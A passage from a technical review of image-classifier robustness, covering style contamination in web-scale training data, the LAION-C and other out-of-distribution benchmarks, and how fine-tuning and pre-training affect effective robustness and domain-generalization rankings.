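This work examined only LAION and ImageNet-1k, so it doesn't give the share of renditions in the pre-training data of BiT-M, ResNeXt-WSL or Noisy Student. This matters for results such as ConvNeXt-B's gain of 10.7 points on ImageNet-R after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. That gain could come from better general features or from drawings among the extra 13 million images. Researchers could test this by running the same classifier on ImageNet-21k and retraining ConvNeXt-B without the renditions. Outsiders can't do the same with the Instagram and JFT-300M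 collections because they are private.

### Is it contamination to learn a style from other objects?

A model that has seen sketches of cats and photographs of dogs may be able to recognise a sketch of a dog. Researchers call this compositional generalisation, because the model combines a familiar style with a familiar object for the first time. It requires more than memory but less than generalising to a style the model has never seen. Kempf and colleagues studied the range between these two by training CLIP models on datasets of comparable size and testing them on the same DomainNet sketches.

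| Styles and classes in the training data | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5% |
| Natural images and several other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of objects outside the test's classes | 36.9% |
| The same, with sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Sketches of unrelated objects raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and together with the other styles they closed about 70% of the gap between the first row and the last. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP benefited in the same way in the 2023 pruning experiment, because it lost the sketches closest to the test images but could still combine the remaining sketches with photographs of the tested objects. Their results make this plausible, but the pruning did not remove whole classes of sketches. The pruned dataset probably still included less similar sketches of the tested objects,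 so the model may not have needed to generalise from sketches of other objects.

Training on images in the test style can also lower accuracy. When the training data included sketches of some of the possible answers, but not of the classes shown in the test images, accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 30.1% without any sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assume that a sketch always shows an object it has already seen as a sketch. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, which supports this explanation.

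The transfer failed almost completely on the very simple line drawings in DomainNet's Quickdraw set. One model correctly classified 50.7% of drawings from classes it had seen in that style but only 1.7% from the other classes, which it had seen in every other style. An analysis of the network showed that it processed these drawings through more separate internal pathways than it used for the other styles. A model that has seen a style may therefore still fail to recognize objects it has not seen in that style, and one that succeeds has learned something beyond the training examples.

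Whether this counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to measure. A model that learned a style from other drawings has a useful skill, and people have also seen many drawings before they are tested on one. But if one model has trained on 16 million renditions and another on a few thousand, the difference between their scores is weak evidence of which architecture or training method handles unfamiliar images better. In that comparison, the renditions in the training data are a confounder, whatever objects they show and even if none of them is a test image.

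Later work starts from this second view. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites the findings on domain contamination and uses an unlearning technique to make CLIP forget certain styles, then tests it on them as if they were new. This takes much less compute than training a model from scratch on filtered data, but a model that has unlearned how to classify sketches may keep features it learned from sketches, so it is a weaker control than LAION-Natural. *LAION-C* (2025) instead changes the test, using a benchmark made for models trained on web-scale data.

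## Can a test be built that web-scale training has not covered?

Retraining a model without drawings, as researchers did with LAION-Natural, is expensive, and outsiders can't do it when the training data is private. They can instead look for test images that are unlike any in the existing model's training data. Li, Klein and colleagues took this approach in *LAION-C*, a proposed replacement for ImageNet-C. They argue that ImageNet-C's noise, blur and JPEG damage was new to networks trained only on ImageNet, but that web collections are full of noisy, blurred and compressed pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to such damage in training.

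The argument is plausible, but exposure doesn't guarantee a high score. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared ALIGN, CLIP and SigLIP, three models trained on images and text. In a task that involved recognising people, slight noise reduced ALIGN's accuracy almost to chance, while CLIP and SigLIP remained stable. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested how common image corruptions affect models that answer questions about pictures, and found that robustness did not depend simply on the number of parameters.

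ImageNet-C is still useful for comparing how well strong models handle common image corruptions, even if it no longer tests how they respond to something new. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a corruption error of 19.6 for its largest network and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, although the two models score within half a point of each other on ObjectNet.

### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and bottle, manually removed pictures that could belong to two classes, and kept 273 photographs for each broad class. They then applied six distortions, each at five strengths, which produced 131,040 test images.

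- **Mosaic** rebuilds the picture from tiles, each cut from another photograph with a similar average color.
- **Glitched** shifts random rectangles sideways, moves the color channels out of alignment and adds horizontal lines.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture as short strokes, each in the average color of the area it replaces.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** lays a grid of 14 by 14 squares over the picture and changes their brightness in a checkerboard pattern.
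- **Geometric Shapes** scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures over the picture, hiding 62% of the object at the weakest level and 93% at the strongest.
- **Stickers** does the same with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs, hiding 66% to 92% of the object.

The team tuned the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a ViT-B did no better than guessing, which gives 6.25% accuracy with 16 classes.

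Only the distortions in the test are meant to be new. The underlying images have been public for years, and LAION-400M contains copies of some ImageNet validation images. A model may therefore have seen the clean version of a test image, though probably not often enough to affect the average score much.

### Are the distortions really unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar damage. This shows that such pictures exist in LAION, but not how common they are. They describe no equivalent search for LAION-C's distortions. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established styles, so LAION probably contains some examples of both.

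The second kind of evidence is that models scored much lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C that the team made with the same 16 classes. But lower accuracy doesn't establish that the distortions are unfamiliar. If stickers hide nine-tenths of a dog, a model may fail because too little of the dog is visible, even if it was trained on many such pictures. The team also chose the distortions and their strengths partly because models scored poorly on them, so the low scores are to some extent a result of the design.

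The third is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Hendrycks and colleagues had used for ImageNet-A. If the feature vectors of the two collections have means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, the distance is

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the average images of the two collections, and the second compares how their images vary. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

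The features came from a ViT-B trained with CLIP's method, so this evidence is not fully independent of the accuracy scores. If CLIP has learned to ignore blur, it will give a blurred dog nearly the same features as a sharp one, and the FID will be small. The small distance for ImageNet-C may therefore reflect CLIP's robustness to those corruptions, which the accuracy scores already measure. *What makes ImageNet look unlike LAION* points out that LAION's makers also filtered their data with OpenAI's CLIP. This may have removed some of the strangest pictures and made LAION look more uniform to a CLIP encoder. Repeating the measurement with an encoder trained only on ImageNet would show how much the result depends on CLIP.

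A more basic problem is that FID compares whole collections. A set of sketches could be far from LAION on average even though LAION contains millions of drawings. Contamination depends on whether the training data contain enough similar images for a model to learn from, and the experiments with renditions suggest that a small share can be enough. Searching for the nearest training image to each test image, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for sketches, would be more informative.

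### What happens when a model trains on the distortions

Li and colleagues also checked whether the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify them. They took a ViT-H pre-trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs, and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions. The table shows its accuracy before and after fine-tuning, the scores of human observers, and the best result by any model in the paper's main comparison.

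| Distortion | ViT-H before | ViT-H after | Average person | Best person | Best model without this fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
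| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57% to 88%, so most of the images can be classified. The team ran this experiment to show that the test is solvable, but the gain is also better evidence than the accuracy comparison that the distortions were new to the network. If the network had already learned to handle them from LAION, fine-tuning should have helped much less.

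The results also give a rough idea of how much of each distortion's difficulty comes from its novelty. The network scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures. Vertical Lines lowered its score by 48.6 points, and fine-tuning recovered 42.4 points (87%). For Stickers, fine-tuning recovered only 57% of the loss, so a large part of that test's difficulty may come from missing information. Longer or better fine-tuning might recover more. The same experiment on ImageNet-C would test the original premise, since a network already trained on blur and noise should gain little from more training on them.

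### How models and people scored

The team tested 58 models. The table shows some of their average scores, along with the results on the two distortions that hide parts of the object.

| Model | Main pre-training data | ImageNet-1k | LAION-C | Geometric Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 30 million images | 89.8% | 67.5% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| EVA02-L | 38 million images | 90.1% | 66.8% | 76.4% | 40.6% |
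| ViT-L, CLIP | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 88.3% | 57.8% | 55.4% | 22.4% |
| ViT-H, CLIP | LAION-2B | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o | Not public | not reported | 54.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Not public | not reported | 50.2% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| BEiT-v2-L | ImageNet | 87.4% | 47.7% | 11.8% | 43.8% |
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 47.1% | 42.4% | 17.6% |
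| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 42.3% | 50.4% | 23.2% |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches, CLIP | LAION-2B | 85.4% | 36.4% | 37.6% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-50 | None beyond ImageNet-1k | 81.2% | 19.9% | 21.2% | 7.0% |

The number of pre-training images predicts these scores poorly. The ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k beat both the ViT-B and the ConvNeXt-B pre-trained on LAION-2B, which has well over a hundred times as many images. Patch size may explain the gap between the two ViTs, but it does not explain the gap to ConvNeXt-B, which was also more accurate on ordinary images.

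The training method seems to matter more, particularly for Stickers. The EVA and BEiT networks learned through masked image modeling, in which a network is trained to predict hidden parts of a picture. In the paper's main comparison, all four of these networks scored at least 34.6% on Stickers, while no other image classifier exceeded 24.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that masked training helps with hidden objects. If so, these networks had trained on a task close to the test, even if no web page contains such pictures. This can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2-L did worse than a ResNet-50 on Geometric Shapes.

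LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models similarly. For the 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so the two tests put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. If exposure to blur and noise were the main reason for high ImageNet-C scores, the order should change more on distortions the models had not seen. However, Li and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, so general accuracy may account for part of the agreement.

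The human scores come from 19 students, who each classified 600 pictures in a darkened booth. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. In the earlier comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The best student averaged 55.2% on LAION-C, and the mean across all students was 47.0%. Four of the models in the table scored higher than the best student.

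However, the best person's 55.2% combines several people's scores. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people attempted each one, and this figure averages the highest score on each. People scored nearly the same as the best models on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, and beat every model at the strongest setting of Vertical Lines. The models' overall lead comes from the other three distortions. Li and colleagues think the models used the background that stays visible when stickers or shapes cover most of an object. Error consistency between people and models never rose above about 0.45, so people and models often made mistakes on different pictures.

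### From artificial distortions to real pictures

LAION-C includes images that few users will need to classify, such as a dog behind 600 stickers. Li and colleagues present their distortions as a proxy for unexpected input in general, but did not test whether LAION-C scores predict performance on any real task.

A classifier's confidence under common digital corruptions gives some information about its failures on real photographs. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers on photographs of ImageNet pictures displayed on a screen or printed on paper. For each classifier, they took the pictures it recognised in their clean form and ranked them by its average confidence in the right answer under digital corruptions. The fifth with the lowest confidence contained 67% of the failures on mildly altered screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. Ranking by confidence on the clean picture gave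 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would contain about 20%. But the study used common corruptions, and it predicted which pictures a given model would fail on, not which model would do best.

The screen photographs come from ImageNet-ES, which *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced as a physical alternative to digital distortion. The dataset contains pictures photographed with different camera settings, with the lights on or off. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) added ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which has 192,000 photographs of objects that do not emit light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these objects are printed pictures, photographed under six lighting conditions. The photographs are new, but they show ImageNet pictures, so they test unfamiliar lighting and camera settings rather than unfamiliar objects or scenes.

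The difficulty of a newly photographed test set also depends on how the photographer sets up the experiment. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, reprinted and rephotographed 20 of the pictures in four ways. With the camera's automatic exposure, 12 model configurations averaged 28% accuracy on the original photographs of these pictures and between 54% and 88% on the new ones. Printing the pictures larger, with the same camera and zoom, raised accuracy from 54% to 86%. A low score on a newly photographed set may therefore reflect small or blurry prints more than unfamiliar lighting.

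The setup can also change which method looks better. Lens, a method that chooses camera settings to suit the model, beat automatic exposure by more than 20 points on the original photographs but did slightly worse in all four new versions. Yuan and colleagues also photographed real objects, but their four scale replicas (a dog, two cars and a frog) are too few to compare models reliably.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

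Computer graphics offer more control, because the designer can change one property and keep everything else the same. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used images rendered from 3D models of 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated, with no background. Vision models and people then chose between two names for each image, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

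Facebook pre-trained SWAG, its successor to ResNeXt-WSL, on 3.6 billion Instagram images. SWAG recognised every upright object but only 70.1% of the rotated ones. The average accuracy of five image classifiers, including SWAG, fell from 99.6% on upright objects to 67.1% on rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on rotated objects, but those who saw each picture for 40 milliseconds scored 69.8%.

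When the researchers rotated the objects by only ten degrees, all five networks scored between 91% and 100%, so the models' drop came from the pose and not from the artificial look of the pictures. The selection of poses did make the test harder for networks, because almost half of the rotated pictures were ones that Noisy Student had misclassified. But even on the rotated pictures that Noisy Student got right, SWAG scored 82% and people nearly 100%. Training on billions of photographs had evidently not prepared SWAG for these viewpoints, perhaps because people rarely photograph a chair from below.

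Vision-language models varied much more. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 97.7% on rotated objects, GPT-4o 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that such models may benefit from having the two names available while they process the image, but also that they may have had a different "data diet". If Google trained Gemini on many rendered objects in random poses, the test resembled its training data, but nobody outside the company can check. The same test can resemble one model's training data but not another's, and a high score doesn't show whether a model was trained on similar images.

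### Choosing hard pictures for vision-language models

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) takes all its pictures from four existing datasets of everyday and street scenes. It selects objects that vision-language models are likely to overlook, such as a small object at the edge of a scene or one with an unusual shape.

To find them automatically, they used models that score how well an image x matches a description c. When contrastive training works perfectly, this score rises with the pointwise mutual information

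PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) · p(c))]

which is positive if the image and the description occur together more often than chance would predict. Lin and colleagues flagged an object if its score was below a threshold or if another description scored higher. They used two scoring models, CLIP and BLIP-2. Objects flagged by one went into an easier set and those flagged by both into a harder one, with some human checking. The benchmark has about 40,000 pairs of an image and an object category, and models answer yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present.

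| Model | Ordinary pairs | Flagged by one scoring model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35% | 64.65% | 68.70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.79% | 64.54% | 63.22% |

These drops are large, since guessing gives 50%. Asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its score on the hardest pairs to 73.45%, but the same request made GPT-4o worse. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025. Those in the LAION-C and rotated-object tests are no newer, and many are several years older, so none of these scores show how models from late 2026 would do.

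It is doubtful that the pictures are out of distribution. A distant pedestrian is hard to see, but street photographs with distant pedestrians are common. Choosing pictures with low CLIP scores selects for difficulty, as did choosing pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong for ImageNet-A. Lin and colleagues estimate that for 49 of 50 open models, no more than 5% of comparable image-text pairs occur in the training data. For closed models, they infer low overlap from a drop in accuracy similar to that of the open models. This inference has the same weakness as the accuracy argument for LAION-C, because hard but familiar pictures would also lower accuracy.

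### How long does a published test stay new?

One safeguard is to use a test published after the training data was collected. LAION-2B is part of a collection released in 2022 and LAION-C appeared in 2025, so a model trained only on LAION-2B cannot have seen LAION-C's distorted test images. Models trained on data collected later may have seen them. None of these studies measured how quickly a published test turns up in training data.

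Training on copies of the test images is probably a smaller risk than training on other images with the same distortions. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C, but its distortions are simple to program, and anyone can apply them to other photographs. The fine-tuned ViT-H gained 30 points this way without seeing any test images. Researchers had already found that some training distortions worked well on ImageNet-C only because they resembled the test's corruptions.

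Developers' filters may also let test pictures through. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that removes a training example only if both its image and its text closely match a test example. If the image is the same but the question and answer differ, the example stays, on the grounds that it teaches something else. That is reasonable for a test of question answering, but the model has then been trained on a picture that another evaluator might want to treat as new.

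Keeping a test private would slow this down, but outsiders could not check its images or labels. Evaluators could instead release new distortions regularly and use human scores to match them in difficulty to the old ones. They could then test each model on distortions published before and after its developers collected its training data. If newer models did consistently better on the older distortions, while models that predate both sets did not, exposure during training would be the likely reason.

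## What happens when a pre-trained model is fine-tuned before it is tested?

Evaluators often test CLIP without training it on ImageNet-1k, but they normally fine-tune BiT and ViT on it first. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on ordinary images and can remove some of the robustness gained from pre-training. A comparison of CLIP with BiT may therefore reflect whether each model was fine-tuned before testing, as well as differences in data or design.

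### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured models' effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning instead of only at the end. In one set of experiments, they took BiT networks pre-trained on JFT and fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1k. In another, they took six networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50, and fine-tuned them on the small images of CIFAR-10. They also trained networks with the same architectures from random weights.

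The pre-trained networks' effective robustness rose during fine-tuning, peaked partway through and then fell. By the end, it had disappeared on ImageNet-V2 and largely disappeared on the newer version of CIFAR-10. Networks trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point, so unfinished training alone doesn't produce the peak. The largest BiT network kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet after fine-tuning finished.

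Effective robustness can fall while OOD accuracy rises. Andreassen and colleagues fitted this line to standard models:

logit(ImageNet-V2 accuracy) = 0.9225 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

The baseline predicts 62.8% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for a model with 75% on ImageNet, and 75.2% for a model with 85%. Suppose a network scores 75% on ImageNet and 66% on ImageNet-V2 halfway through fine-tuning, and 85% and 75.2% at the end. Its effective robustness falls from 3.2 points to zero, but most users would want the finished network because its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is 9.2 points higher.

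Networks partway through fine-tuning correctly classified some images that the standard models missed. For 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, no standard model gave the right label, but the best BiT network at its peak classified about a tenth of them correctly. These 237 images came from 198 classes, and the team found no pattern when they looked through them.

To vary the amount of pre-training data, the team used BiT networks pre-trained on random fractions of JFT and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The peak rose with the number of images up to 32 million and then levelled off. The team suspects it levelled off because all these networks had the same number of pre-training steps, and Djolonga and colleagues' results support this. Training on ImageNet-1k after pre-training on ImageNet-21k and before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about one point.

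In a zero-shot test, a BiT network pre-trained on JFT had as much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 as CLIP, although BiT's ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower. Training a new final layer on ImageNet removed CLIP's effective robustness. Much of CLIP's apparent advantage over fine-tuned classifiers on ImageNet-V2 may therefore come from skipping this training.

Part of the peak may also come from using ImageNet accuracy as the measure. Shi and colleagues found that this biases zero-shot comparisons, and the same bias may affect a network halfway through fine-tuning. Some of the later fall may therefore only reflect ImageNet accuracy becoming a fairer measure of the network's ability.

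Attempts to preserve the peak in effective robustness failed. When a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy dropped from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not improve effective robustness, so forgetting the original task is probably not the main cause of the lost robustness. Fine-tuning on only the hardest CIFAR-10 images raised effective robustness but lowered ordinary accuracy.

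Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, also tracked models during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 231 models from a ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, using seven methods that update different parts of the network. For the OOD tests, they trained on one style from DomainNet and tested on the others. OOD performance rose, levelled off and declined only slightly after convergence. They did not adjust it for ordinary accuracy, so effective robustness could still have fallen.

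Resistance to deliberate attacks changed differently during fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% after about 400 steps and then fell to about 10%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose to around 90%. An evaluator who used attacks as a substitute for OOD tests would therefore stop fine-tuning too early. Every model had the same pre-training, so the study can't show whether a larger pre-training dataset would change either pattern.

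### Fine-tuning on small datasets

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a user adapts a model to a small, specialised set of images. Its benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight ImageNet test sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C, and two sets of photographs that software converted into cartoons and drawings. For each set, the researchers fine-tuned a model on that set and tested it on the other seven.

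The robustness improvement after fine-tuning on set i is the average change in accuracy on the others:

RIᵢ = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ over j ≠ i of (accuracy on set j after fine-tuning − accuracy on set j before)

The mean robustness improvement (mRI) is the average of the eight results (n = 8), in percentage points. Unlike effective robustness, it does not adjust for ordinary accuracy. The table shows results for a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches. Every model had been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k before the experiment. AugReg is a training recipe that uses strong image distortions and regularization.

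| Pre-training set | Average OOD accuracy before | mRI (points) | Average OOD accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, AugReg | 42.7% | +1.3 | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-21k | 50.1% | −0.1 | 50.0% |
| ImageNet-21k, AugReg | 57.8% | −5.5 | 52.3% |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6% | −38.0 | 22.6% |
| LAION-2B | 61.5% | −38.1 | 23.4% |

The two models pre-trained on web data had the highest accuracy before fine-tuning and the lowest after it. They also learned from captions, whereas the ImageNet models learned from class labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. Comparing CLIP models with each other isolates it better. Among those with 32-pixel patches and no earlier training on ImageNet-1k, mRI was −7.3 for a model pre-trained on 100 million LAION pairs, −23.8 for 400 million and −33.0 for 2 billion.

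The losses also occur after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, so unusual drawing styles don't explain them. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs lowered the LAION-2B model's accuracy on renditions by 32.5 points, compared with 2.7 for the ImageNet-21k model with AugReg. A CLIP model lost more accuracy when it was fine-tuned on fewer ImageNet images.

However, the size of the collapse depends heavily on the training settings. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. When Hwang and colleagues switched to the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.00001, which is closer to common practice for CLIP, the LAION-2B model's mRI improved from −38.1 to −4.8. The model still reached 99.7% accuracy on the images it was fine-tuned on, so the improvement was not simply the result of a failure to learn them.

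The web models still lost the most under these settings, but after losing 4.8 points the LAION-2B model was at about 56.7%, well above where the ImageNet-1k model started. For CLIP models without earlier ImageNet training, the losses were 2.2 points with LAION-400M and 2.6 with LAION-2B, too close to show a clear effect of dataset size. The experiments are good evidence that large-scale pre-training doesn't protect a model from careless fine-tuning, but weak evidence that a smaller dataset is the better starting point.

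Some of the benchmark's training and test images also overlap. ImageNet-C and the two converted sets all derive from ImageNet's validation photographs, and ImageNet-R shares pictures with ImageNet-Sketch. Fine-tuning on one of these sets therefore exposes a model to versions of images in another, which may explain part of the ImageNet-1k model's small gain.

### Which failures can pre-training repair?

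The different results on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R suggest that pre-training helps with some distribution shifts and not others. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) tested 55 pre-trained models that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, using 78 models trained from scratch as the baseline. No pre-trained model had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Some of the pre-trained models had far more effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch.

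Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pre-training can help a model extrapolate but does not correct biases it learns from the fine-tuning data. A model has to extrapolate if, for example, it is trained only on daylight photographs and tested on night-time ones. It may learn a bias if most cats in the fine-tuning data are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. It may then rely on the background and misclassify an outdoor cat, even though it has seen some outdoor cats.

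They prove a version of this for logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose one feature measures darkness and is zero in every daylight training image. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its feature, so the weight for darkness never moves from its starting value. Pre-training can give it a useful starting value, whereas a random one may mislead the classifier at night. The training data fully determine the weights for features that do vary, wherever those weights started. In general, if the training images span only part of the feature space, the final weights are

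ŵ = w* + (the part of the starting weights at right angles to that space)

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. If those data favour indoor cats, w* contains the bias and pre-training can't remove it.

This matches the pattern in Andreassen and colleagues' results, since ImageNet-V2 contains little that is new and ImageNet-R contains a lot. But the theorem doesn't apply directly to their BiT experiments. They trained only the networks' final layer, so pre-training determined the features and not the starting weights.

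To test the idea on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. The first two versions introduced nothing new at test time. In one, a color tint that was correlated with particular classes during fine-tuning no longer was, and in the other, some classes became more common. In the third version, the test images had tints that were absent from training, and in the fourth, they were upside down. Pre-trained ViTs had almost no effective robustness on the first two versions and a substantial amount on the last two.

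The team also trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, then used it to split each test set into two parts, one that looked like ImageNet and one that didn't. Pre-trained models had higher effective robustness on the part that looked unlike ImageNet. They had very little effective robustness on either part of ImageNet-V2, perhaps because its images are harder but not unfamiliar.

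In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender to guess hair color. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, CLIP had little effective robustness, as measured by its accuracy on the group it classified worst. Researchers then fine-tuned it on just 64 images, pairing each real portrait with an edited copy that differed only in hair color. The resulting model had both high accuracy and high effective robustness, although all 64 images showed women. Pre-training evidently helped the model apply what it had learned to men, while the edited pairs removed gender as a clue to hair color.

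These experiments treat test data as "new" if it differs from the fine-tuning data, even if similar data appeared in pre-training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found domain contamination, so some of the apparent extrapolation may be recognition of a style seen in pre-training.

### Pre-training in domain generalization benchmarks

Domain generalization is the task of learning from several kinds of images, called domains, and classifying images from a new domain. Researchers usually compare methods with DomainBed, a collection of datasets and shared rules. One of its datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes. Researchers train a model on three of these styles, test it on the fourth, and repeat until they have tested on each style. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses this protocol,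 and it does not use test images even to choose training settings.

The protocol doesn't exclude the held-out test images, or images like them, from pre-training. Nearly every method starts from a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet or a web collection. When photographs are the held-out style, an ImageNet backbone has already learned from more than a million photographs.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for signs that performance came mostly from the pre-trained backbone. They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the final layer and so relies more on pre-trained features. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels, linear probing scored 97.7% on PACS photographs and full fine-tuning scored 97.4%. On PACS sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, linear probing scored 45.9% and full fine-tuning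 77.1%. On OfficeHome, a dataset of household and office objects in four styles, linear probing averaged 67.9% and full fine-tuning 65.5%.

When Yu and colleagues used a backbone pre-trained with MoCo-v2, which learns from images without labels, full fine-tuning clearly beat linear probing on OfficeHome, at 57.3% against 43.4%. They concluded that such backbones leak less information about the test. This is plausible, but linear probing may also do worse because features learned without labels are harder for a single layer to separate into classes. A backbone pre-trained on photographs is also still familiar with that style, even if it never saw labels.

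They then re-ranked ten training methods. The table shows the rank and average accuracy of six of them over five datasets.

| Method | Labelled ImageNet, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1st (72.9%) | 1st (69.0%) | 1st (73.8%) |
| CORAL | 2nd (70.9%) | 3rd (67.8%) | 3rd (71.9%) |
| Fishr | 3rd (70.2%) | 8th (65.4%) | 6th (71.8%) |
| SagNet | 4th (70.2%) | 9th (65.2%) | 9th (71.2%) |
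| Ordinary training | 6th (69.6%) | 6th (65.7%) | 5th (71.8%) |
| RSC | 7th (69.0%) | 2nd (67.9%) | 2nd (72.0%) |

SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, ranked first throughout. Fishr and SagNet, both designed to make a network respond similarly across domains, beat ordinary training with the usual backbone but not with MoCo-v2. RSC moved from seventh to second. With the ViT, only 0.4 points separate second place from seventh, so the order of the methods in that range means little.

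Yu and colleagues also changed the number of training settings they tried and, on the two largest datasets, held out two domains at a time. The changes in rank therefore don't come from pre-training alone. But RSC also overtook ordinary training on the three datasets where they still held out one domain, which makes the backbone a likely cause.

Training from scratch is the cleanest control, but only the two largest datasets have enough images for it. The rank correlation between the methods' results from scratch and their results with a pre-trained backbone was 0.26 for ImageNet pre-training with labels, 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3. The rankings from backbones pre-trained without labels were thus closer to the ranking from scratch, though ten methods are too few to estimate the correlations precisely.

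### Images that CLIP had already learned

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, kept the pre-trained backbone and divided the test images instead. They used a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely it matched each test image to a phrase naming the correct class:

alignment = cos(image vector, text vector of the correct label)

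The pre-trained model's alignment between a test image and its label predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION did. A similar training image evidently helps little if the model hasn't learned to connect it with the right word. The researchers then split five DomainBed datasets into images with high and low alignment.

| Method | High alignment | Low alignment | All images |
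|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
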